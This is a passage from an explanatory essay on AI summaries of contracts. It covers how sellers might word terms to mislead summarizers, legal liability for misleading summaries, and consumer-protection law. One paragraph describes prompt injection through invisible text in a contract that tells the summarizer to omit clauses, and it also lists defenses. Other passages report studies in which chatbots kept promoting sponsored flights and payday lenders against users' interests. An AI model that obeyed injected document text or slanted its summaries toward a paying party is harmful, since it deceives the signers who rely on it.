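A seller can influence even an independent summary, because the seller writes the contract. It could run several drafts through popular chatbots and keep the wording that produces the mildest summary. AT&T did much the same with human readers when it tested its arbitration mailing.

The errors researchers have already found suggest what such a company would try. It could split a right and its exceptions between distant sections, or move an unwelcome term into a separate policy that the contract only mentions. It could also word an unusual term to resemble a common one, since models tend toward the typical reading. The daycare center, for example, could remove the heading "Waiver of claims" and define "care services" in section 19 as services that parents accept at their own risk. The contract would still contain the waiver, but both a summarizer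 and a parent would be more likely to miss it.

No public case seems to show a seller doing this on purpose, and intent would be hard to prove because contracts were full of scattered exceptions long before chatbots existed. An honest seller could also use the same tests to find the terms chatbots miss and rewrite them more clearly.

A cruder method is to hide instructions in the file. Text that a person can't see on the page, such as an instruction to leave out a clause or call the terms standard, may still reach the summarizer. A language model receives the contract and the user's request as one stream of text, so it can treat part of the contract as an instruction. Security specialists call this "prompt injection", and the OWASP Gen-AI Security Project ranks it among the ten main risks for AI software.

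Companies that make summarizers can train their models to describe a document rather than follow instructions in it. They can also compare the text in the file with what is visible on the page and alert the user to any difference. Hiding instructions is riskier for a seller than drafting confusing terms, because hidden instructions would be hard to explain as an accident. But defenses against hidden text don't help with a confusing clause that is visible to everyone.

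### Who should the summarizer work for?

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that the companies behind AI systems should owe users a legal duty of loyalty, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. The main concern is that developers will design chatbots to keep people using them. The duty would forbid a developer from letting that interest shape a chatbot at the user's expense. According to the paper, correcting one bad behavior isn't enough, because the developer will have the same conflict of interest when it makes its next decision.

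The argument applies well to a chatbot that someone has chosen to advise them, but less well to Docusign, whose paying customer is the party that sends the contract. No company can be fully loyal to both a daycare center that wants a waiver and a parent who would be better off without it. A narrower duty might work, under which a platform that offers signers a summary must include the terms most likely to deter them from signing. Some senders would probably then turn the summaries off, leaving their signers with none.

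*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues for another option, in which general assistants stay on the buyer's side and merchants who want an AI to sell for them use a separate agent that openly represents them. This would at least tell people whose agent they are dealing with. But labels made little difference in the e-book experiment, so people would also need easy access to their own assistant.

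Telling a model to be loyal isn't a reliable substitute for either reform. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But even then, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

Users may be able to partly protect themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test with ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. With two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero. A tenant could ask for a table of every fee, every deadline and every right they would give up, with clause numbers, before asking whether the lease is a good one. Nobody seems to have tested this on contracts, but a table, like a fixed list of questions, makes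 omissions easier to notice because a missing answer leaves an empty row.

The people who need protection most may not get it this way. Maier and colleagues also had users describe serious money problems to assistants instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials. Someone in that position isn't comparing products and may not think to ask for a table. Someone who wouldn't click once to open a license agreement is also unlikely to copy it into another app. Signing platforms could make this easier with a button that sends the document to a summarizer of the signer's choice.

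Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of the instructions that companies give their models and of how the models behave. For contract summaries, an auditor could take contracts whose material terms are already known and compare the summaries signers see with those the same model writes under neutral instructions. Suppose a lease has ten terms that favor the tenant and ten that favor the landlord. If the platform's summaries include eight of the first group and five of the second, they slant toward the tenant by 30 percentage points. If the neutral summaries slant the same way by 5 points, the platform's instructions or design probably account for the other 25. The auditor should also have people read the summaries, since Cho and colleagues' reviewers noticed a slant that the count of facts didn't show.

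An audit that looks only for false statements would miss most of this. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) sets out grading rules for company chatbots that tell customers what a policy owes them. An invented fee or deadline counts as a false claim, however politely worded, but a true statement never does. These rules are sensible for catching lies, but a summary that left out the tenant's exit fee would pass. Misleading statements are also hard to grade. In the persuasion experiments where participants could lie, judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

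Auditors would have to publish their methods in detail, because small technical choices can change the results greatly. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt to repeat the flight test, the AI judge had too little room to finish its answers, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% implied by the original results. A platform that made the same mistake could report in good faith that its assistant was almost free of bias.

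The most useful figure would be the share of bad contracts that get a reassuring summary, which is 43% in the example based on Kamenica and Gentzkow. To estimate it, an auditor would need a set of contracts that independent lawyers and consumers had judged bad for the signer. The auditor should also ask how the platform chose its current summary style. If the platform tested several styles and kept the one that produced the most signatures, its test records should show whether the extra signatures came mainly from people with good contracts or bad ones.

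## Is a person bound by terms that the summary got wrong?

Suppose a gym's one-year contract lets members leave early if they pay $200, and an AI summary reduces this to "Cancel any time". A customer reads only the summary, signs the contract, and leaves after three months. The gym then asks for the $200. The line in the summary was literally true, but the customer took it to mean that leaving was free.

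No published decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to have settled whether an AI summary changes a signer's obligations. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a related complaint against the chatbot's maker about faulty confidentiality agreements, but the court has not yet ruled. A lawyer's column in Precision Farming Dealer found no decisions interpreting contracts that AI alone had drafted. The best guide is therefore older cases in which people misdescribed documents, where the outcomes depend largely on who gave the description.

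### The gym's own summary in English law

English courts apply the duty to read strictly. In *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited* (1934), a café owner in Wales signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading all of it. The machine failed, but the owner lost the case because the form excluded every warranty, including those the law would normally imply. Lord Justice Scrutton explained that, without fraud or misrepresentation, a signature binds the signer, and it is "wholly immaterial" whether they have read the document.

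The Court of Appeal applied the exception for misrepresentation in *Curtis v. Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* (1951), reproduced in the legal database Trans-Lex. Mrs. Curtis took a white satin wedding dress to be cleaned, and a shop assistant asked her to sign a paper headed "Receipt". When she asked why, the assistant said, in effect, that the cleaners wouldn't accept certain risks, such as damage to the beads and sequins. The paper actually excluded liability for any damage, however it arose. The dress came back stained, and the court refused to let the company rely on the exclusion, even though the assistant's mistake was honest.

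The judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Somervell thought the exclusion had never become part of the contract. Lord Justice Denning thought a company that creates a false impression of a clause can't rely on the clause beyond what the company described, so these cleaners could still have refused to pay for damaged sequins. He added that a half-truth is enough, because what a statement leaves out can make it "literally true but practically false".

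"Cancel any time" fits that description well. On Denning's reasoning, the contract would remain in force but the gym couldn't collect the $200. A court would have to extend the case slightly, because it concerned a clause excluding liability rather than a fee.

The customer's position would be weaker if the summary didn't mention leaving. Denning thought that simply handing over a form could sometimes suggest that it contained no exclusion. The result in *Curtis* didn't depend on this remark, so later courts needn't follow it. Still, a summary is more likely than a form alone to give that impression, because readers expect a summary to include the most important terms.

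The gym's best reply comes from *Peekay Intermark Ltd & Anor v Australia & New Zealand Banking Group* (2006), which the London barristers' firm Maitland Chambers summarizes. A bank employee led an investor to believe that his company would own an interest in a Russian government bond. The final documents described a different investment, and he signed them without reading them properly. The bank argued that the documents had corrected the earlier description, whether or not he had read them, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

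The gym acted much more like the shop assistant than the bank, though it could likewise argue that its contract corrected its summary. The bank described an investment in conversation and then sent documents for an experienced investor to study. The gym described the contract itself to a consumer at the moment of signing, so that they wouldn't have to study it.

### The same summary in the United States and the EU

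US courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a statement of judge-made rules by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. Open Casebook's *Avoidance of Contract / Defects in the Bargaining Process* reproduces several of the relevant sections. To escape the gym contract, the customer would have to establish four things:

- **A misrepresentation.** Section 159 defines this as an assertion that doesn't match the facts. Under section 161, silence counts as an assertion in a few situations. One is when a person knows that they must disclose a fact to stop an earlier statement from misleading. This covers half-truths, and the gym knows about its own fee.
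- **Fraud or materiality.** Under section 162, a misrepresentation is material if it would be likely to lead a reasonable person to agree. The gym can therefore lose even if nobody there meant to mislead anyone.
- **Inducement.** The summary must have contributed to the decision to sign. A customer who never read the line about canceling can't complain about it.
- **Justified reliance.** Section 164(1) requires that the customer had good reason to rely on the statement.

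If all four are present, the contract is voidable. This means the misled person can choose whether to continue with it, as Martin explains in *Fraud and Misrepresentation*. That remedy suits a member who wants to leave the gym, but it is less useful to one who likes the gym and only wants the fee removed.

Under Section 163, some misrepresentations prevent a contract from forming at all. LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation* gives the example of Alphonse, who secretly swaps the agreed document for another just before Gaston signs. The rule applies only when the signer had no reasonable chance to learn the real terms. It probably wouldn't apply to the gym's customer, who could have opened the contract.

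US courts once disagreed about whether failing to open the contract also makes the customer's reliance unjustified. According to an old treatise chapter, *Negligence As Affecting A Misrepresentation In The Execution*, a railway company had to compensate a passenger it had removed from a freight train, even though he could have learned from his ticket that it wasn't valid there. Courts in other states were less sympathetic to people who could have discovered the truth by reading.

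The modern rule is more forgiving. Under Section 157 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a person's fault in not discovering the facts doesn't bar relief for a mistake, unless they failed to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. Section 172 has a similar rule for misrepresentation. Trusting the gym's own account of its contract is hardly bad faith. But the customer still needs a ground for relief, such as misrepresentation, and not having read the contract isn't one.

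The American Law Institute's newer *Restatement of Consumer Contracts* fits the gym even better. Section 7 makes a term unenforceable if a business obtained it through deception, intentional or not. Examples include fine print that contradicts an earlier promise and a presentation that obscures a charge. The customer could avoid the fee alone, or the whole contract if the fee undermined its value. Wilkinson-Ryan (2025), in *The Psychology of Misleadingness*, calls this Restatement the first coherent expression of the common law's interest in policing deception. She thinks the older doctrines are so narrow that they seem to apply only to obvious villains and perfect innocents. But courts don't have to adopt section 7, and the Restatement still lets most fine print bind people who never read it.

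The EU has no general law of misrepresentation, so whether the customer can undo the contract depends mainly on national law. But a 1993 directive prevents businesses from enforcing unfair standard terms against consumers, and courts judging fairness must consider all the circumstances in which the consumer agreed. In *Pereničová* (2012), a Slovak lender told a couple that the annual rate on their loan was about 49% when it was about 59%. The EU Court of Justice held that such a misleading statement could count as evidence that the contract's terms were unfair, but didn't by itself make the contract invalid. A misleading summary would probably have a similar effect.

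### What if the signing platform wrote it?

Now suppose the gym sends its contract through an electronic-signature platform, and the platform's AI writes "Cancel any time". Section 164(2) of the *Restatement (Second)* covers misrepresentations by someone outside the contract. The customer can still cancel, unless the gym acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the misrepresentation, and has given something of value or relied significantly on the contract. Three months of access to the gym is something of value, so the dispute would depend on what the gym knew or had reason to know.

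Older writers gave the customer less protection. Williston, in *Misrepresentations By Third Persons*, wrote that a third party's fraud was normally no reason to cancel a contract unless that person was, or claimed to be, the other side's agent. Page, in *Advantage Taken Of False Statement By Other Who Is Not Agent*, added that a party who knew of the fraud and took advantage of it couldn't keep the benefit. Under Section 164(2), a reason to know is enough, even without actual knowledge.

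A gym would have reason to know if several former members had complained that the summary promised free cancellation, or if the gym had previewed the summary, as Docusign lets senders do, and left the line in. But "reason to know" doesn't normally include a duty to investigate, so a gym that never looks at the preview may be in a better legal position than one that looks and misses the problem. This gives senders a reason not to check, even though a quick check could help many signers.

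The customer wouldn't need to prove what the gym knew if the summary counted as the gym's own statement. The California Supreme Court has quoted a rule from the *Restatement of Agency* that lets people cancel a contract if they relied on untrue statements by an agent the other side had entrusted with negotiations. The rule applies even if they had reason to know that the agent wasn't authorized to make those statements. If the platform were such an agent, a customer who relied on its summary could cancel even if the gym didn't know about the error.

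The gym chose the platform, pays for it and can switch the summaries off. It also benefits if they persuade people to sign. But the platform doesn't negotiate for the gym, and the gym doesn't write or approve the text. Leaving a default setting on seems too little to make the platform the gym's agent. The case for agency would be stronger if the gym had deliberately switched the feature on and the summary appeared under its logo, because a customer could reasonably believe that the gym endorsed it.

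*The Bot Gave Away the Store* considers a similar problem with customer-service chatbots. One chatbot gave a customer a coupon code for an 80% discount, which it had no authority to offer. The business owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit, so no court had to decide whether the discount was binding. Someone who reads a signing platform's summary can more plausibly argue that relying on it was reasonable, because an ordinary statement about cancellation is far more believable than an 80% discount.

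Section 7 of the *Restatement of Consumer Contracts* might support a simpler argument. It applies to a deceptive "act or practice by the business", and switching on a feature that obscures a charge could be such a practice. No court seems to have considered this question.

English law also tends to protect a party who knew nothing about a third person's misrepresentation. The main exception concerns people who guarantee someone else's debts. In *Barclays Bank v. O'Brien* (1993), a husband told his wife that a mortgage over their home was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks, when in fact it had no limit. She signed it at the bank without reading it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to let the bank enforce it against her because the bank had good reason to suspect that a husband in his position might mislead his wife, and it hadn't taken reasonable steps to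 make sure she understood.

The wife's position resembles the customer's because she relied on a bad oral summary by someone outside her agreement with the bank. But the court was concerned with the special risk that spouses and others close to a borrower will sign against their own interests. A gym membership doesn't raise that concern, so the customer would probably need to show that the gym knew about the error or that the platform acted for the gym.

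### What if the customer asked a chatbot?

The customer is in the weakest position if their own chatbot produced "Cancel any time". The gym offered a contract with a clear fee and had no part in the mistake. If the customer could get out of the contract because of that mistake, the gym could never be sure that a signed contract was binding, because it cannot know what each customer's chatbot wrote.

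US mistake law leads to the same result. Under section 154(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, people bear the risk of a mistake if they know their knowledge is limited but treat it as sufficient. Someone who reads a 100-word summary of a contract usually knows they haven't seen everything. The rule fits omissions better than false statements, because a customer who asks "Is there a fee for leaving?" and is told "No" may reasonably think they know the answer. But to get out of the contract, even that customer would normally have to show something more, for example that the gym had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

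The result can change if the gym learns what the customer believes. Under section 161(c), a party who knows that the other side is mistaken about the contents of a written contract, and keeps quiet, is treated as having confirmed the mistake. A customer who emails the gym before signing to ask "My summary shows no fee for leaving. Is that right?" is therefore in a better position even if the gym never answers. It would probably not be enough for the gym to know that chatbots often miss the fee, because the rule requires it to know that the particular customer is mistaken.

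English law is no more lenient. In *Saunders v. Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow had broken her glasses and asked what a document was before she signed it. A man told her that it gave her house to her nephew, but it transferred the house to him, and he used it to borrow money. The House of Lords held that she couldn't disown the document against the lender, which had done nothing wrong. A customer who is able to read an ordinary gym contract but relies on an inaccurate summary has little chance of disowning it either.

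German courts have been more generous in one respect. They have allowed people who signed a document without reading it to undo the agreement if they had a definite but wrong idea of its contents. The signer must then compensate the other side for any loss caused by relying on the agreement. A chatbot's summary could give someone such an idea, whereas a person who reads nothing usually has no definite idea of the terms.

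Evidence is easier to find than it would be after a conversation with a friend, because the chat log may show exactly what the customer asked and read. The log can also hurt the customer. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a court that used a chief executive's ChatGPT records as evidence of his intentions before finding that his company had breached a contract. The gym's customer would have a harder case if the log showed that the chatbot wrote "I may have missed some fees, so check section 9."

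Unfair-terms law still applies, because it concerns the contract and not the summary. In the EU, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the business's favor. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test. Both generally exempt the main price from review if the contract states it clearly, and the UK also requires it to be prominent. US courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, but Wilkinson-Ryan notes that they do so only in extreme cases.

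A court would probably enforce a $200 fee. When the customer leaves after three months, the gym loses nine payments of $40, or $360, minus whatever it saves by having one fewer member. Under section 356 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a fixed payment for breaking a contract must be reasonable compared with the expected or actual loss, and $200 seems to be. The gym could also argue that a member who uses a right to cancel isn't breaking the contract. A $2,000 fee would be much easier to challenge, whatever the summary said about it.

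The wording of the contract may help the customer more. If the fee clause has two reasonable meanings, then under section 206, courts generally prefer the one that is worse for the party that wrote the clause. A customer might show that several chatbots read the clause as allowing free cancellation. This would be weak evidence that the clause is ambiguous, since chatbots also misread clear clauses.

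### Do disclaimers change the answer?

The gym could print "Read the full agreement before signing" below the summary. It could also add a non-reliance clause to the contract, in which customers confirm that they haven't relied on anything outside it.

England's Court of Appeal considered both kinds of protection in *First Tower Trustees Ltd v CDS (Superstores International) Limited* (2018). A retailer had asked its future landlords whether a warehouse had any environmental problems. Their lawyers replied that the landlords had not been notified of any, "but the Buyer must satisfy itself". Before the lease began, the landlords' agents learned of asbestos so dangerous that a contractor refused to enter the building. The landlords had agreed to correct any answer that became wrong, but they did not tell the retailer about the asbestos.

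The trial judge found a clear misrepresentation, despite the warning to check, and ordered the landlords to pay £1.4 million. He also rejected their defense based on the lease's non-reliance clause. According to Maitland Chambers' account of *First Tower* (2018), the Court of Appeal confirmed that such a clause must pass a legal test of reasonableness, which the landlords' clause had failed. The retailer was a business, whereas a gym customer would use the fairness test in the Consumer Rights Act. A gym would struggle to justify a clause that let it benefit from its own misleading summary.

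The landlords' silence is also relevant to summaries that go out of date. If the gym had no cancellation fee when its AI wrote the summary, but later introduced one without updating the summary, Section 161 in the United States would lead to a similar result to *First Tower*, because the gym would know that its earlier statement had become misleading.

A warning is more useful if it changes what the reader believes. A customer who reads "Read the full agreement" still thinks that cancelling is free. "This summary doesn't cover fees" corrects that impression, although it doesn't reveal the $200. The simplest solution is to add two words and write "Cancel any time for $200".

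US law is more favorable to businesses. Wilkinson-Ryan points out that disclaimers can undermine the claim that a customer was justified in relying on a statement. But under section 7 of the *Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, a contradiction in the fine print is part of the deception and doesn't excuse it. Courts that follow the older approach may therefore decide a case differently from those that adopt the *Restatement*'s.

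Wilkinson-Ryan also tested what ordinary people think by showing each of 1,501 Americans one of three advertisements with either a specific disclaimer or a vague one. The bank advertisement resembles the gym example because it promised a "No Fee Checking Account" that charged $9 a month if the balance was below $500.

| Advertisement | Disclaimer | Misleading | Customer agreed to the term | Customer should be able to cancel or get the deposit back |
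|---|---|---|---|---|
| $499 refrigerator | Real price is $623 | 90.5% | 51.6% | 58.0% |
| $499 refrigerator | Price may vary, terms apply | 89.1% | 38.9% | 61.7% |
| Car insurance that covers "everything" | Glass damage not covered | 50.0% | 86.6% | 26.0% |
| Car insurance that covers "everything" | See terms | 68.8% | 79.9% | 33.5% |
| "No fee" bank account | Minimum balance required | 76.7% | 78.8% | 23.5% |
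| "No fee" bank account | Terms apply | 85.1% | 79.0% | 24.9% |

Most people thought the bank's advertisement was misleading, but nearly as many, or even more, thought the customer had agreed to the fee, and only about a quarter thought he should be able to cancel. People responded differently to the refrigerator case, perhaps because they are especially hostile to misleading prices. The results also suggest that specific disclaimers reduce complaints about insurance more than complaints about prices.

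These opinions affect who brings a case, though they don't decide it. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (2019) found that fine print discourages people from complaining or warning others, even when it contradicts what a seller told them. Telling people about consumer-protection law reduced their belief that the written contract is final, but didn't eliminate it. So the gym's customer may pay a fee that a court would refuse to enforce. If 100 customers leave and ten object, the gym still collects $18,000 of the $20,000 it asked for.

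### Why consent to data use is different

Suppose the gym also wants to share records of members' visits with an insurer, and relies on their consent to do so. Its AI summary reads "We use your visit records to improve our classes" and doesn't mention the insurer. In contract law, the gym could start by pointing to a signature, but the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the gym. Article 4(11) requires consent to be informed, and Article 7 requires the "controller", the organization that decides how to use the data, to be able to demonstrate that the person consented.

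The leading decision is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-61/19* (2020), which concerned a mobile phone company that kept copies of customers' identity documents. Its contracts stated that customers had been informed and had consented. The court held that the company had to prove that customers had actively consented after receiving clear information about all the circumstances of the data use. A signed contract with a ticked box wasn't enough if the company had ticked the box before the customer signed, or if the terms could mislead people about whether they were free to refuse.

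The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), from the board of EU data-protection regulators, include the purpose of each use of data in the minimum information that people need. The guidelines allow companies to layer this information, with a short notice that links to a longer one. But if the gym's own summary is the first layer, and it mentions classes and hides the insurer, the gym would find it very hard to prove that members knew what they were agreeing to. Members wouldn't have to show that the summary induced them to sign. If their consent is invalid and the gym has no other legal ground, it can't share the records.

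The platform's summary creates a similar problem. The gym can't defend itself, as it might under section 164(2), by showing that it acted in good faith and had no reason to know about the error. It has to prove that members were properly informed, and evidence that they saw a misleading summary while signing makes that harder. If the gym named the insurer prominently in its own consent request and the platform's summary merely left the insurer out, the gym could reasonably argue that it had met its duty.

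If a member's own chatbot left out the insurer, the consent is probably valid. The GDPR requires the gym to give information in a form that people can easily understand. It doesn't require the gym to prove that each member understood it, and the gym has no control over a chatbot the member chose. In this respect, the GDPR is closer to contract law than to the stricter theories of medical consent.

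Article 7 also determines what "cancel any time" means here. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so the gym couldn't charge members $200 to stop sharing their records with the insurer, even if the contract and every summary stated the fee clearly.

### When software accepts the terms itself

AI agents can now book appointments and buy goods, and may click "I agree" without showing the user the terms. The law firm Cripps argues in *Artificial acceptance* (2026) that English law treats such an agent as a tool because it has no legal identity, and that its user is bound as long as the seller gave fair access to the terms. Many US states also have a law that lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Cripps considers this fair because users choose what to delegate, while sellers can't tell whether a customer is using AI. The second reason will weaken if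 agents start identifying themselves to websites, and a seller that knowingly designs its terms to mislead agents would be in a much worse position. Otherwise, a customer whose agent joins the gym after misreading the fee clause is likely to owe the $200, just like one who relied on a chatbot's summary. Consent under the GDPR is less certain because it has to express the person's own informed wishes, and an instruction to "find me a gym" doesn't show whether the person agrees to share visit records with an insurer.

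## Who is liable when a summary misleads?

A customer who can't get out of a contract may still be able to make someone else pay for the mistake. Suppose the gym's customer read "Cancel any time", signed, left after three months and paid the $200 fee. They could try to recover the money from the gym, the signing platform, the company that built the language model, or a professional who passed the summary on.

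No court seems to have ordered compensation for someone who signed a contract because of a misleading AI summary. The closest rulings concern an airline's chatbot and Google's AI search summaries. Most claims are also difficult because courts compensate people much more readily for physical injuries than for careless words that only cost them money, a harm lawyers call "pure economic loss".

### The business that wants the agreement

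The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already traveled, and linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within days, but the airline refused a refund.

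To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. The tribunal found all five. Air Canada suggested that it wasn't liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the price paid and the price with the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

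The gym's customer could use the tribunal's reasoning about the second page, because the full contract was also one click away from the summary. But a contract has more authority than a web page. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, but never gave the tribunal a copy. The tribunal therefore didn't decide whether contract terms can override a chatbot's answer, and a gym would bring its contract to court.

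The decision carries little weight as a precedent, because this tribunal's small-claims rulings don't bind any court. In *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental milestone. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) calls it a "low-level decision" that analyzes the problem superficially. For example, the tribunal didn't explain what Air Canada should have done to make its chatbot accurate.

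A business's main defense is therefore that it took reasonable care to prevent the error. That is more convincing for a chatbot that answers thousands of different questions than for a fixed summary of the gym's own contract, which an employee could check in minutes. The defense is harder to use in England against a company that bought memberships for its staff, because under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 the gym would have to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe its own statement.

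### When a regulator steps in

Few people will sue over $200, so regulators may have more influence on how businesses use summaries. In the UK, the main one is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Under its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 9, 2026), a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The guidance also covers information an agent produces, which seems broad enough to include a summary, and warns businesses against misleading customers through what an agent leaves out.

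A business that buys its AI from a supplier may break the law if it doesn't check that the supplier trained the AI properly. US contract law, by contrast, can favor a gym that never looks at the platform's preview of a summary.

The guidance isn't binding law, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, and a court could disagree with it. The binding rules are in consumer legislation, especially the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The CMA can enforce them without going to court first and can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a gym with a turnover of £2 million, 10% would be £200,000, so the limit is £300,000. The CMA may also make the business compensate customers, but an individual customer can't rely on it doing so.

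In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices. The FTC has to show that a statement or omission was material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive anyone. "Cancel any time" would probably meet this test, and the gym's best defense would be that the fee was too prominent for a reasonable customer to miss.

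Individuals can't sue under section 5, but states have similar laws, most of which let consumers sue. Some also provide minimum damages or require the business to pay the consumer's legal fees, which can make even a $200 case worth bringing.

### The platform that shows the summary

A signing platform works for the sender, so a signer first has to show that the platform owed them a duty of care. In England, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) established that people can recover purely financial losses from someone who took responsibility for the accuracy of a statement. But the bank in that case won because it had given its opinion of a client's finances "without responsibility". Docusign's disclaimers serve the same purpose.

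A later case is more helpful to signers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a mortgage lender hired a surveyor to value a modest house and passed the report to the buyer, who bought the house without getting another survey. The surveyor had not noticed that a chimney lacked support, and it later collapsed. The House of Lords held the surveyor liable to the buyer despite a disclaimer. The surveyor knew that the buyer would probably rely on the report, and it was unreasonable to exclude liability to someone buying an ordinary home.

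A platform also knows that signers will probably rely on its summaries. But the buyer had paid for the survey through the lender, while signers pay nothing, and a signer can check a summary much more easily than a buyer can inspect a chimney. A signer would have a stronger claim if the platform had encouraged them to rely on the summary instead of the contract.

The platform could also argue that it only passes on what the sender wrote. Two German courts considered a similar argument from Google in 2026 and reached different results. In the Munich case, when people typed a publisher's name into Google, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, then described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company.

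The Munich court, LG München I (2026), held on May 28 that the overview was Google's own statement. The AI had organized the results in its own words and added claims that none of the linked pages made. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a person who makes a false statement is liable for it even if others could disprove it. It also noted that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link, which is also true of contract summaries.

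Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark dispute over AI Overviews that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court thought users would see these overviews as a search format rather than as Google's own advertising. The text largely matched the ordinary search results, and every statement linked to one of those results. By this reasoning, a platform that linked each line of its summary to a clause in the terms might be in a better legal position than one whose summary included a nonexistent right to cancel for free.

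Neither ruling decides whether a misled reader can recover money. The claimants were businesses that objected to how the overviews described them or used their brands. The Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims but didn't award damages. It made the order under a rule that doesn't require fault. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

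### The developer of the model

The developer is harder to hold liable because it usually doesn't know the reader and didn't decide to show them the summary. Product liability partly avoids this problem by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also covers free products that a company supplies as part of its business, so a free chatbot could qualify.

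The directive still wouldn't help the gym's customer, because pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability under it. Privacy infringements don't either, which rules out the usual harm from a bad summary of a privacy policy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same gap for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for lost money, and JPMorgan makes the client bear any losses from its agent. Customers can still bring claims under national contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

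A patient who is physically injured after reading a faulty medical summary has a better chance, but the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, the EU Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. A developer would argue that a summary is also just information. The patient could reply that the error came from running defective software, and courts will have to decide which description fits.

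The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Member states must pass their own laws to put the rules into effect. Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of December 4.

The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules, but members of the European Parliament disagree about them. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would excuse as "innovative". The comparison works well for AI that injures people but is less helpful for a bad contract summary, since product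 liability rarely covers purely financial losses.

Developers also protect themselves with disclaimers. Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that the major providers of AI for businesses don't guarantee accuracy and typically limit damages to the previous 12 months' fees. If a $20-a-month consumer plan had the same limit, each user could recover at most $240. That would cover the gym's fee but not a family's losses after a daycare accident. Courts have not yet tested these terms, which can't excuse fraud or gross negligence.

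Disclaimers are contractually binding only on people who agreed to them. Someone who pastes a lease into a chatbot has usually accepted the developer's terms, but someone who reads a platform's summary may never have seen them. A disclaimer can also act as a warning that makes it less reasonable to rely on an answer.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia defamation case, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it wrongly said the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. The journalist hadn't believed it. A signer who believed a summary would have a stronger case, especially if the warning was in small print.

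### Is a summary unlicensed legal advice?

US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice. A summary that gives a lease's renewal date is probably just information, but an answer to "Can I safely ignore this clause?" looks much more like advice because it applies the law to one person's situation.

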